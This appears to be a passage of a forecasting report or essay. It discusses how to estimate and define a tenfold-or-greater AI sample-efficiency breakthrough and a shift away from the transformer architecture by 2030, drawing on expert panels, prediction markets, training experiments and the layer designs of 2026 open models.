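# Estimating the probability of unlikely AI breakthroughs by 2030: sample efficiency and architecture shifts

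## The two breakthroughs and the people asked to forecast them

Forecasting a technical breakthrough means estimating the probability that it happens by a stated date. Two possible breakthroughs in artificial intelligence (AI) get a lot of attention. One is a large gain in sample efficiency, which is how much a system learns from a given amount of data or experience. The other is an architecture shift, in which a new design replaces the transformer, the type of neural network behind the leading general-purpose models. For each, the question is how likely it is to happen by 31 December 2030, and how anyone could arrive at a defensible estimate.

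### Sample efficiency

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of one) in a passage of text. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to make the correct token slightly more likely next time. After training on trillions of tokens, the model can write code and pass exams. A more sample-efficient model would become equally capable with far less text.

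Researchers also call this data efficiency. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey of methods for adjusting AI systems after their main training, offers a simple measure of it, the number of training examples each method needs to reach a given accuracy. If one method needs 10,000 worked examples to reach 90% accuracy and another needs 1,000, the second is ten times as sample-efficient, at least on that task and at that accuracy, but comparing whole models is harder.

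Compute efficiency is how much a system learns from a given amount of computation, and it can change independently of sample efficiency. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats computation, dataset size and model size as three distinct inputs to training. A developer who is short of text can train the model on the same text several times. Each pass takes as much computation as fresh text would, though the model may learn less from it. A method that helped the model learn more from those extra passes would raise sample efficiency, but it might well lower compute efficiency because each page would take so much computation. An engineer might also find a way to halve the computation without reducing the amount of text the model needs, which would raise only compute efficiency. A headline about "more efficient training" can refer to either, so it makes sense that *Adaptation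 of Agentic AI* treats such comparisons as meaningful only when researchers report data and computation together.

People are the usual evidence that much better sample efficiency is possible. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a start-up called Safe Superintelligence, made this argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, and that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, yet does not make the model's kind of mistakes. One objection is that evolution did the early training. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement, which human ancestors practised for many millions of years, but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them.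 He concludes that people have a better way of learning and that a machine could have it too. He concedes that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make human learning harder to copy.

### Architectures and the transformer

An architecture is the structure of a neural network: which operations it applies, and how information moves between them. Researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017. Its characteristic part is the attention layer. Inside the model each token is a list of numbers, and an attention layer compares each token with the others, scores how relevant each one is, and mixes their information into the token's own list in proportion to the scores. In the sentence "The nurse phoned the plumber because her sink had flooded", attention lets "her" draw directly on "nurse", however many words stand between them. Another layer then processes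 each token by itself, and the model repeats the pair dozens of times. (In models that write text, a token may draw only on the tokens before it.)

Older recurrent networks read a text in order and kept a running summary of fixed size. This takes little compute, but the summary loses details. Attention keeps the whole text available, but doubling the text's length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Much of the search for a successor to the transformer aims to avoid that growth. Some models now combine recurrence and attention, and deciding whether such a hybrid still counts as a transformer is a separate problem.

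Either breakthrough could happen without the other. A better training method might let an ordinary transformer learn as much from a tenth of the data. A new architecture might replace the transformer because it processes long documents with less compute, even if it learns no more per page. The two breakthroughs therefore need separate probabilities, although a design that learned from much less data would give laboratories a strong reason to switch.

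### Whether AI needs either one

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation report that language models mostly drafted and people reviewed, describes a split over artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. One camp expects the present approach to reach AGI with more computation, more data and incremental improvements. Its main evidence is the scaling laws, measured regularities that link a model's error to the amount of computation and data used. These laws have held over several orders of magnitude, and the camp sees no principled reason for them to fail at any particular point. If human text runs short, developers can train on synthetic data, which is text generated by models.

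The other camp thinks current systems are missing something. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award laureate, argues that systems built on predicting the next token lack a model of the world and cannot plan, and he has proposed a design that learns abstract representations from observation instead. Sutskever's objection is about learning itself. He told Patel that the supply of data is finite, and that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference without transforming everything. A month later, at least one measure showed no slowdown. Sarma and colleagues cite a December 2025 measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which the newest model could complete longer software tasks than the exponential trend predicted. This counts against an early plateau, but it does not settle the argument, because new training techniques can produce a rising trend as easily as scale can.

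If Sutskever is right, the change would produce a system like a keen fifteen-year-old, who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor on the job. Patel added that many copies could learn different jobs at once and pool what they had learned, which no human workforce can do. That prospect helps explain investors' interest. Safe Superintelligence has raised $3 billion. Flapping Airplanes, a younger laboratory that set out to solve the data-efficiency problem, raised $180 million in seed funding, according to the Harvard Department of Statistics, in *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026). The scaling camp also has a financial stake in the dispute, and the firms that spend most on computing infrastructure often make the boldest claims about what it will produce.

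We also can't infer a forecaster's probability for 2030 from the camp they belong to. An enthusiast for scaling may still expect a new architecture soon because a cheaper one would sell, while a critic may feel certain that the transformer will be replaced but expect it to take twenty years.

### Why such events are hard to forecast

Each breakthrough happens once or not at all, so forecasters cannot estimate its probability from repeated trials. There are few past cases, and people can disagree about which ones count. Trend lines, the usual tool of AI forecasting, do not help much either. Extrapolation assumes continuity, as Sarma and colleagues point out, and a breakthrough interrupts it.

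From October 2026, a little over four years remain before the deadline. In that time, someone must have the idea, show that it works, show it again at large scale, and persuade the leading laboratories to rebuild around it, though some of this may already have happened. Sutskever recalls that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 of 2017's graphics processors. He and Patel agreed that the design did not become famous at once. It became standard after people had validated it with more and more computation. A successor could therefore be in a modest paper today, alongside dozens of ideas that will lead nowhere, and an outside forecaster would have little basis for telling them apart. It could also be unpublished. When Patel asked how to close the gap between human and machine learning, Sutskever replied that he had many opinions but was not free to discuss them.

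### Probability, odds and Bayes' rule

A probability for an event like this expresses a degree of confidence, because there is no long run of repeated trials to count. Odds are often easier to work with. They are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 20% gives odds of 0.20/0.80, or 1 to 4. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability.

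A base rate is how often events of the same kind have happened. To take an invented example, if 3 of 30 comparable designs had displaced the leading one within five years, the base rate would be 10%. A forecaster could start from that figure before looking at any details, but it is difficult to decide which designs are comparable.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply, so that about one in five of the events she puts at 20% occurs. A single event cannot test this. If another architecture displaces the transformer in 2029, a person who gave that a 20% chance might still have been right to do so. Judging calibration takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and Sarma and colleagues report that the field lacks these for AGI.

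Bayes' rule gives the size of the change when new evidence arrives. In its odds form it is one multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the event is coming, divided by its probability if the event is not coming.

In a hypothetical example of the method, a forecaster gives an architecture shift by 31 December 2030 a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4. A laboratory then publishes an encouraging result for a new design. If such a result is twice as probable when a shift is on the way as when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 2. The new odds are 1/4 × 2 = 1/2, and the new probability is 0.5/1.5, or about 33%.

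Counting cases shows why this works. Suppose 20 of 100 possible futures contain the shift, and the encouraging result turns up in 60% of those 20 (12 futures) and 30% of the other 80 (24 futures). Someone who has seen the result must be in one of those 36 futures, and 12 of them contain the shift, so its probability is now one in three.

The update depends on the ratio, not on how impressive the result looks. If equally impressive results are just as common when no shift is coming, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 20%. A disappointing result with a ratio of 1/2 would lower it to about 11%. Further good news multiplies the odds again, but its full ratio applies only if it is independent of what the forecaster already knew, so two articles about one experiment count as one piece of evidence. The arithmetic is simple, and disagreements are nearly always about the starting probability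 and the ratio.

### Who supplies the numbers

The most carefully built source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that at its public launch in November 2025 the panel had 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts comprised 119 people from AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees and 68 economists. The institute sought experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. It invited highly cited AI researchers, people who had written top-rated conference papers, economists who study technology, contributors to leading models, staff of well-funded AI companies and researchers at policy institutes, and it let invitees recommend others.

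Superforecasters are people who forecast accurately in earlier tournaments. Most of LEAP's superforecasters finished in the top 2% of a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The tournament's questions were about geopolitics, so this record is evidence of forecasting skill but not of knowledge about neural networks. The public group is mostly people who put real effort into the institute's earlier online studies, and the institute weights their answers to match the US population.

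Each monthly survey has five or six questions. The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year, superforecasters $1,000, and members of the public $8 per survey, plus prizes for accuracy. People seem to take it seriously, since the median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster spent 90.

LEAP's panel has some weaknesses for forecasting these breakthroughs. Economists and policy specialists make up 187 of the 339 experts, which suits questions about jobs or electricity better than questions about attention layers. People working at top AI laboratories made up 18% of the institute's original target list but only 8% of the first survey's respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14% of the target list but 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for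 both imbalances, and their headline results barely changed. But reweighting cannot recover what the missing laboratory staff know, and those staff are the people most likely to have seen an unpublished successor to the transformer.

AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI, surveys only researchers who have published at leading machine-learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the results of its 2023 survey. The researchers know the subject, but their pay has not depended on their accuracy, and those who reply may differ from those who do not. Murphy and colleagues note that respondents to the survey Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2018 had less time in the field and fewer citations than nonrespondents, and that both traits were associated with more optimistic views on the timing of human-level AI.

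Metaculus and Manifold are websites where anyone can register and forecast, so neither selects a panel. Metaculus collects probabilities, scores them once the outcome is known, and publishes a combined figure. Manifold runs markets in play money, so a user who bets wrong loses only standing on the site. Users buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and a price of 20 on a share that pays 100 implies a probability of 20%.

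Turnout figures for such platforms can overstate how many people forecast regularly. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the Metaculus Cup, a recurring tournament, drew 1,130 people in spring 2026, about twice as many as the previous autumn. Only 54 of them forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, up from 42 in the autumn. Sarma and colleagues add that the participants may lean towards particular kinds of technologist. They consider prediction platforms well calibrated on short, well-specified questions, but warn that this calibration may not carry over to events without precedent.

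No large expert panel appears to have asked directly for the probability of either breakthrough by the end of 2030. LEAP came near the subject in its eighth wave, when panellists considered which factors would enable or block AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute describes that wave in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Direct estimates come only from open forecasting platforms and bets between individuals, and their meaning depends heavily on how each question was worded.

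## Defining a sample-efficiency breakthrough

"A breakthrough in sample efficiency" is too vague to forecast. A method that halved the text needed to train a language model might count, and so might a robot that learned to fold shirts from five demonstrations. Before assigning a probability, forecasters have to specify what a judge should measure, what the result has to beat, and by how much.

### Text, trials and examples

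Researchers usually measure a language model's sample efficiency by the amount of training text it needs to reach a given loss, which is its average error when predicting the next token of unfamiliar text. To compare two training methods, they run the new one on D tokens, then work out how many tokens, D′, the old one would need to reach the same loss. The gain is D′/D. If the new method needs 200 million tokens to reach a loss that the old method reaches with a billion, it is five times as sample-efficient.

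A reinforcement learning system learns by taking actions and receiving rewards, so people measure its experience in trials or hours of practice. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, AlphaStar learned the strategy game StarCraft II from human games and then from 13,300 years of play against itself before it reached the top league. The essay contrasts this with EfficientZero V2, a 2024 system that gets only about two hours of play on each Atari game. On a scale where 1 is a human baseline, EfficientZero V2 averaged 2.43 and scored 1.29 on the median game, though it did badly on some games with rare rewards. It needs little play because it learns a model of the game, tests moves in that model before making them, and reviews its past play as the model improves.

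In a reply to the essay, Steven Byrnes, who thinks the brain learns far more efficiently than current algorithms do, asked whether the imagined moves count as trials. His example was AlphaZero, which played 40 million games against itself. If it had needed only 100 games on a real board to learn the rules and could have imagined the rest, Byrnes would still care about the 40 million total, while an engineer with one slow, expensive robot would care about the 100 real games.

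People also call a model sample-efficient when it picks up a new task from a few examples after training. A leading language model can often use an unfamiliar notation after seeing it once. Its parameters stay the same, and attention lets it draw on the example while it writes. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* treats recent scores on the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks as a sign that models need less and less data to grasp a new abstract pattern.

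A developer can improve this kind of quick learning by training on more text, which does nothing for the first measure. Patel thinks this is roughly what has happened. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), he argued that laboratories have mostly broadened and improved their data, and that it is unclear whether they have made much progress on learning from it. He points out that in reinforcement learning a model may attempt each practice problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student would try it once or twice. Models can therefore learn quickly in conversation and still need large training sets. A forecasting question has to specify which measure it uses, and training text is the best choice here because most of the public claims and experiments concern it.

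### How much less text people need

Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens by adulthood. He puts the training sets of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A training set of 10 trillion tokens is 50,000 times what the person takes in, and one of 100 trillion is 500,000 times.

Flapping Airplanes puts the human advantage in data efficiency even higher, at between 100,000-fold and a millionfold, as reported in The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. According to IQ.wiki's *Flapping Airplanes*, the company bases this on a person meeting a "few billion text tokens by adulthood", which is at least ten times Patel's figure. If the person meets 3 billion tokens, a factor of 100,000 implies a training set of 300 trillion tokens, which is possible at the top of Patel's range, but a factor of a million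 implies 3,000 trillion, which is beyond it. The company's website gives an email address for people who dispute the estimate.

All of these figures leave out what people see, hear and touch. *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*, a forum post, converts the raw sensory stream into about 1,000 trillion tokens a year. Its author calls this a high upper bound, because most of the stream would compress to very little. Patel's own allowance for the senses is far smaller, at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. The choice between these numbers decides the answer:

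| What the person takes in | Ratio to a model trained on 10 trillion tokens | Ratio to a model trained on 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million tokens of language (Patel) | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| 3 billion tokens of language (the "few billion" in IQ.wiki) | about 3,300 | about 33,000 |
| 100 billion tokens, senses included (within Patel's range) | 100 | 1,000 |
| 18,000 trillion tokens, senses included (18 years at the rate in *Data and “tokens”*) | the person takes in 1,800 times more | the person takes in 180 times more |

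The best objection to the last two rows is that blind people are as intelligent as anyone else, though they lack visual input. Byrnes thinks that vision supplies more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain (he says he did not double-check this, and that the calculation is controversial), so losing it should greatly damage general intelligence if intelligence depended on the amount of sensory data. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in much less than 200 million tokens of language. This seems to me a strong reason to put little weight on the raw sensory totals, though it does not show that the right allowance for sensory data is zero.

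### Evolution, breadth and brain size

Sutskever answered the evolution objection by pointing to recent skills such as mathematics. Another reply is that the human genome holds far less information than the parameters of a leading model, which take up terabytes. Patel gives the genome's size as 3 gigabytes, or one byte for each of its about 3 billion letters. Two bits per letter are enough because there are only four possible letters, and *AI Learning Efficiency*, a Wellesley College page, puts the raw information at about 700 megabytes. Patel guesses that evolution found good learning goals and good settings for the learning process, and that each brain still has to learn its own connections.

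The reply counters the idea that people inherit a trained network, but it does not show that they learn new tasks from scratch. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues gave people a simple platform game, then disguised its objects so that players could no longer recognise a ladder or a key. Completion times rose from under 2 minutes to over 20, so people who finished the undisguised game that quickly were evidently relying mostly on what they already knew.

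Life experience cannot be the whole explanation either, because trained models have plenty of experience too. Patel says an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language, whereas developers still commission work from hundreds of experts for each skill they want a trained model to have. Byrnes similarly argues that no known general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds and then learn to drive from 30 hours of practice. The essay's author replied that there was perhaps a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2, with some standard additions, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving experience, which is still far more than 30 hours.

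The ratios are also an unfair comparison, because the two learners don't reach the same level. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens can answer questions about law, medicine and medieval history that no eighteen-year-old could, and some of its training text went towards that breadth. A model that knew only what one teenager knows might need much less text, but nobody has measured how much less. Patel's point about new skills limits this objection, since breadth does not explain why a model needs so many examples to learn one narrow skill.

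Finally, the brain may simply be bigger. Patel takes it to have about 100 trillion connections, against roughly 5 trillion parameters in a leading model, and larger models do learn more from each token. The scaling law in DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" paper gives a limit to this effect. It has the form

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and E is a floor that no amount of either can remove. The paper's fitted exponents are about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β. When a developer divides a fixed amount of computation in the best way between size and data, the parameter term comes out at β/α, or 0.82, of the data term. Now make the model infinitely large. The parameter term vanishes, so the data term can grow to 1.82 times its old value with no change in the loss. The tokens needed then fall by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), which is about 8.5. Patel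 rounds this to 10 and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve. That follows if the Chinchilla law holds so far outside the range its authors tested, and if the training method stays the same.

The comparison with humans is decent evidence that large gains are possible, but it would make a very poor resolution criterion because the ratios in the table range from less than one to half a million.

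### What experiments have achieved

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how to train a language model when text is scarce but computation is unlimited. They expect developers to face a similar situation because, by the estimates they cite, web text grows about 3% a year while the computation spent on pretraining grows fourfold. They took 200 million tokens of web text and first tried the standard remedies, repeating the text and enlarging the model. Both helped until the models overfitted, which means they fitted the training text too closely and did worse on unseen text. The best loss from these remedies was about 3.75.

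They then raised the weight decay, which discourages overfitting by pulling parameters towards zero. The best value for their largest models was over 30 times the usual one. With this change, loss kept falling as the models grew, and the fitted curve levelled off at 3.43. They also tried ensembling, which means training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions. This may help because each model picks up different features of the data. The fitted curves levelled off at 3.17 for infinitely many, infinitely large models.

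To express that as a saving in data, the researchers also tuned the standard recipe on 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve through its best losses. The curve reaches a loss of 3.17 at a little over a billion tokens, or 5.17 times the original 200 million. Nobody can build the model that this factor describes, but the best ensemble the researchers trained, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, had a factor of 3.75.

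Kim and colleagues found gains of about fivefold at every size they tested, up to 1.6 billion tokens. To estimate whether the gain would survive at the scale of a leading model, they rely on fitted curves of the form E + A/D^α, where D is the amount of data and E is the floor. If two methods share the same E and α, the new one reduces the data needed by a factor of (A_old/A_new)^(1/α) at every scale. The fitted exponents were close, between 0.23 and 0.24, and the floors were between 1.89 and 1.96.

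But a difference of 0.07 between floors matters more as the data grows. On a rough calculation from the same curves, the standard recipe is about 1.8 above its floor at 200 million tokens and would be only about 0.13 above it at 15 trillion, roughly what Meta used for the largest Llama 3 model. An error of 0.07 is therefore negligible at 200 million tokens but about half the remaining gap at 15 trillion. The claim of a lasting fivefold gain is plausible, but the authors call this part of the analysis preliminary.

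The same paper shows how much a reported gain depends on the baseline. The team gave an existing 3-billion-parameter model further training on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models, each trained with repeated passes over 4 billion tokens, scored 40.6% on average, compared with 39.2% for a model trained on 73 billion tokens using an earlier team's recipe. The paper reports this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. Part of the gain came from ordinary tuning, since smaller batches and repeated passes raised a single model's average score from 30.6% to 35.8% before ensembling. The 73-billion-token model kept its original settings.

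A public contest, *NanoGPT Slowrun*, has since gone further on even less text. Every entrant gets the same 100 million tokens and unlimited computation, and the lowest loss on held-out text wins. (The older BabyLM challenge also restricts entrants to a child-sized body of text, but puts less emphasis on using more computation to make up for it.) In March 2026 the organisers reported a tenfold gain within a few weeks (Q Labs, *NanoGPT Slowrun*, 2026). An ensemble of models with 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in all, matched the loss that a standard baseline would need a billion tokens to reach. The ensemble had 180 parameters for every token, whereas the Chinchilla rule of thumb is 20 tokens for every parameter. Entrants who keep testing ideas on the same held-out text may favour methods that suit that text, so a fresh test would make the result more convincing.

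Two other methods change the training data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes work by Lee and colleagues (2026), who first trained a model on about 160 million tokens of patterns generated by simple grid rules, with no human language. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than one that started from scratch. Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write new documents related to those in its training set, then added them to the training text. Their runs used up to a trillion tokens, far more than the others. The method recovered up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much distinct text would have brought. If scores rise by the same amount with each doubling of data, that is equivalent to roughly a sixfold increase in data (20^0.6 is about 6), not a 12-fold one.

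There is a tenfold gain in sample efficiency at 100 million tokens, but at a trillion tokens the evidence points to a smaller gain, measured in different units. Leading models use at least ten times that much text.

### Two questions that people have forecast

Metaculus question 14415, *Will high-impact research on reducing the sample complexity of Large Language Model...* (2023), dates from January 2023 and covers pretraining research that appears before 2026. Sample complexity is the number of examples a method needs to learn something. The community forecast was 65% in December 2024, from 31 forecasters, and had fallen to 50% by November 2025, from 33.

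A forecast of 50% is odd with under two months to go. If forecasters had agreed on what would count, they could have checked whether it had already happened, and the forecast should have been close to 0% or 100%. Some of the individual forecasts may have been years old. The headline wording may also explain the 50%, because it doesn't specify a factor, baseline or scale, and people usually judge whether research was "high-impact" years later. Kim and colleagues had published their fivefold result that September, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it was high-impact. Metaculus closed the question to forecasts at the end of 2025 and scheduled its resolution for 1 January 2027, which allows a year for a paper's influence to become clearer.

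The Manifold market *Will there be a more sample-efficient pretraining algorithm than next token prediction* uses a much more specific definition. Traders bet on whether such an algorithm will be widely known before 2027, and the price in July 2025 implied a 43% probability. The algorithm must learn from unlabelled data and show scaling trends that beat next-token prediction for a given amount of data. It may use more computation, and it may do worse in small runs, as long as the trends put it ahead at 15 trillion tokens and 10^26 arithmetic operations. Researchers must accept it as broadly superior, and someone must use it to train a model at least as good as GPT-4, though the market's creator will wait until July 2027 for that model.

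These criteria deal with scale and computation, but they require only a "meaningful" improvement and don't give a number. Surprisingly, the gains measured by Kim and colleagues would not count even at full scale, because their models still predict the next token. A trader who believed that ensembles would cut data needs tenfold should therefore still have bet on "no". A diffusion language model might qualify, since it learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a passage, and each repetition of the text can hide different ones.

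### Criteria a judge could apply

A usable question for 2030 might read as follows:

> By 31 December 2030, a team publishes a method that trains a language model on D distinct tokens and matches a baseline model trained on at least 10 × D distinct tokens, both in loss on held-out text and on a set of tests named in advance. The baseline uses the best openly documented training recipe as of October 2026, including repeated passes over the text, and has been tuned as carefully as the new method. The baseline is trained on at least 10 trillion distinct tokens, and results extrapolated from smaller runs do not count. Any text used to train helper models counts towards D. There is no limit on computation. An independent team confirms the factor by 30 June 2031.

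Each condition blocks an easy way to reach "yes". *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* notes that four passes over the same text work almost as well as one pass over four times as much, so a new method could appear nearly four times as sample-efficient as a single-pass baseline just by repeating its data. The fixed date keeps the target from moving as ordinary training recipes improve. The rule about helper models matters because a small model can learn from a larger model's output and so benefit from all the data the larger model was trained on.

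Under these conditions, a real discovery in 2030 would resolve as "no" if it had worked only on small models or if a laboratory kept it secret. The probability of this event is therefore lower than the probability that somebody finds the method.

The threshold changes the question even more. At tenfold, the new model gets a trillion tokens, and known techniques might be enough if someone could afford them. At the Slowrun's ratio of 180 parameters per token, an ensemble for a trillion tokens would have 180 trillion parameters, about 36 times Patel's figure for a leading model. A large run may not need that ratio. Kim and colleagues also compressed an ensemble of eight models into one and kept 83% of the benefit, but they still had to train all eight first. A forecast at this threshold therefore depends largely on how much the training would cost and whether laboratories run short enough of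 text to pay for it.

With a thousandfold improvement, the model would get 10 billion tokens, still 50 times what Patel thinks a person takes in. No published result comes near this. Under the Chinchilla law, using bigger models would by itself cut the data needed by a factor of about 8.5. Even Core Automation, a start-up founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, is aiming for only 100 times less data, according to The Decoder. Flapping Airplanes talks of new loss functions and perhaps of replacing gradient descent, the procedure nearly all neural networks use to adjust their parameters. In *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, David Cahn, one of its investors, says the research approach the company follows involves long bets that may take five to ten years. Counting from the company's launch in January 2026, that would be 2031 to 2036, after the deadline.

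Any result that meets the thousandfold threshold also meets the tenfold one, so the thousandfold forecast cannot be higher than the tenfold forecast, and on this evidence it should be far lower. New results should move the two forecasts by different amounts. If a team repeated the Slowrun's tenfold gain on a trillion tokens next year, the tenfold forecast should rise sharply, but the thousandfold forecast should barely move if the team had used a larger ensemble to do it.

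## Defining an architecture shift

Whether anything has replaced the transformer depends on how much of a model can change before people stop calling it a transformer. According to Raschka's *A curated reference for modern language-model architectures*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 93 layers that pass information between tokens. Only 24 of them use the kind of attention described in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. One forecaster might call K3 a transformer with more efficient parts, and another might call it the transformer's successor. If a model like K3 led every benchmark in 2030, they could agree on all the technical facts and still disagree about whether an architecture shift had happened.

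### What attention does and costs

An attention layer turns each token's list of numbers into three shorter lists, called the query, the key and the value. For the word "her" in the earlier sentence about the nurse and the plumber, the layer multiplies the query by the key of each earlier token, number by number, and adds up the products to get one score per token. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer then averages the tokens' values using those weights. If "nurse" has a weight of 0.8, most of the information the layer passes to "her" comes from "nurse".

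The number of scores grows with the square of the text's length, from about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens to about 2 million for 2,000. Memory use also grows with every token, because the model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach estimates that the cache of a 70-billion-parameter model takes up roughly 320 gigabytes for a text of a million tokens, more than most hardware can hold.

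Dubach also cites a proof by Duman Keles and colleagues that attention's computation must grow quadratically with input length unless a foundational conjecture in complexity theory is false. The proof applies only to attention, so a layer that computes something else can still avoid this growth. The writer Gwern, who compiled a bibliography of possible remedies, once wrote that transformers couldn't feasibly take whole books as input. But several leading open models now accept about a million tokens, and all of them still have attention layers.

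### What the alternatives change

The mildest fixes limit which tokens the attention layer scores. In sliding-window attention, each token attends only to the most recent tokens, such as the last 128 in some of Xiaomi's models. In sparse attention, a first step that uses little compute picks out the most relevant earlier tokens, perhaps 2,048 of them, and the layer scores only those. Most people would still call either model a transformer, because it still compares queries with keys and averages values.

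Linear attention drops the softmax. The layer can then multiply each key by its value as the token arrives, add the result to a running total, and discard the token:

new memory = old memory + key × value

output = query × new memory

The memory stays the same size however long the text is. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, the memory holds 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers. A KV cache stores 256 numbers per token, so it outgrows this memory after 64 tokens, and at a million tokens it is about 16,000 times as large. Newer designs are meant to reduce how much detail a fixed memory loses. A DeltaNet layer reads what its memory already holds for a key and writes only the correction, and a "gated" version also lets old entries fade. Kimi K3 uses a variant of this in its other 69 layers.

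State-space layers, of which the best known is Mamba, also update a memory of fixed size:

new memory = A × old memory + B × input

output = C × new memory

In Mamba these multipliers depend on the current token, which lets the layer retain some tokens and ignore others. The equations are those of linear attention if A leaves the old memory unchanged, B is the key, and C is the query. An engineer could describe the same layer as attention or as recurrence, so its name doesn't reliably indicate whether the model is still a transformer.

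In a hybrid model, the fixed-memory layers process most of the text with little compute, and a smaller number of attention layers can still retrieve an exact name or figure from much earlier.

Two other well-known changes don't alter attention. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the layer that processes each token separately with several alternative layers, as Raschka explains, and uses only a few of them for any one token. A diffusion language model fills in hidden words over several passes, but the network that predicts them is often a transformer, so a developer can switch to diffusion without changing the architecture.

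### What the leading open models use

These are the seven highest-scoring models in Raschka's catalogue of open designs. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks.

| Model | Released | Score | Layers that pass information between tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro-RL (Xiaomi) | September 2026 | 46.3 | 60 sliding-window attention, 10 full attention |
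| Step-5 Preview (StepFun) | September 2026 | 43.7 | 69 sliding-window attention, 23 sparse attention |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | 43.6 | 69 linear attention, 24 full attention |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai) | August 2026 | 41.8 | 34 linear attention, 11 sparse attention |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (Alibaba) | August 2026 | 39.8 | 36 linear attention, 12 sparse attention |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (DeepSeek) | September 2026 | 39.5 | 38 compressed sparse attention, 2 sliding-window attention |
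| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | October 2026 | 38.9 | 46 sliding-window attention, 16 full attention |

None of the seven uses full attention in every layer. Three replace about three-quarters of their attention layers with linear attention, and the other four keep attention in every layer but restrict or compress it. These changes can save a lot of memory. Moonshot's previous generation had attention in all 61 layers and needed 68.6 kilobytes of cache per token, while K3 needs 27 kilobytes despite having nearly three times as many parameters.

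Some developers have gone further and replaced most or all of the attention layers. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra has 48 Mamba-2 layers and 12 attention layers, and its index score is 22.9. InclusionAI's Ling 2.6 has 70 linear attention layers and 10 attention layers, and scores 17.0. The 7-billion-parameter xLSTM has no attention, and Raschka gives no index score for it. According to VentureBeat's *Attention ISN'T all you need?!*, the start-up Manifest AI made another attention-free model, Brumby-14B, as a variant of Alibaba's Qwen3 for $4,000 and got comparable performance. That price excludes the cost of training Qwen3, but it suggests that researchers can test a new kind of layer without paying for a full training run.

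Alibaba and Moonshot tried hybrids on smaller models before committing to them. Alibaba released Qwen3-Next in September 2025 and moved its main series to the same design five months later. Moonshot released the 48-billion-parameter Kimi Linear in October 2025 and the 2.8-trillion-parameter K3 nine months later.

MiniMax, by contrast, dropped linear attention after using it in earlier models. Its October 2025 flagship, M2, returned to full attention in all 62 layers, and the company kept that design through two updates. M3, released in June 2026, has sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers and no linear attention. A forecaster who extrapolated from MiniMax's early hybrids would have been wrong about its next several models, and the same could happen with Moonshot or Alibaba.

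Developers of closed models may not disclose their architectures. Raschka describes xAI's August 2025 release of Grok 2.5 as a rare look at a production model, and it had ordinary attention in all 64 layers. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models alternate sliding-window and full attention, and Google's largest open Gemma 4 model has 50 sliding-window layers and 10 full ones. This is modest evidence that these companies still relied on attention when they built those models, though their closed flagships may be quite different.

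### The wager between Frankle and Rush

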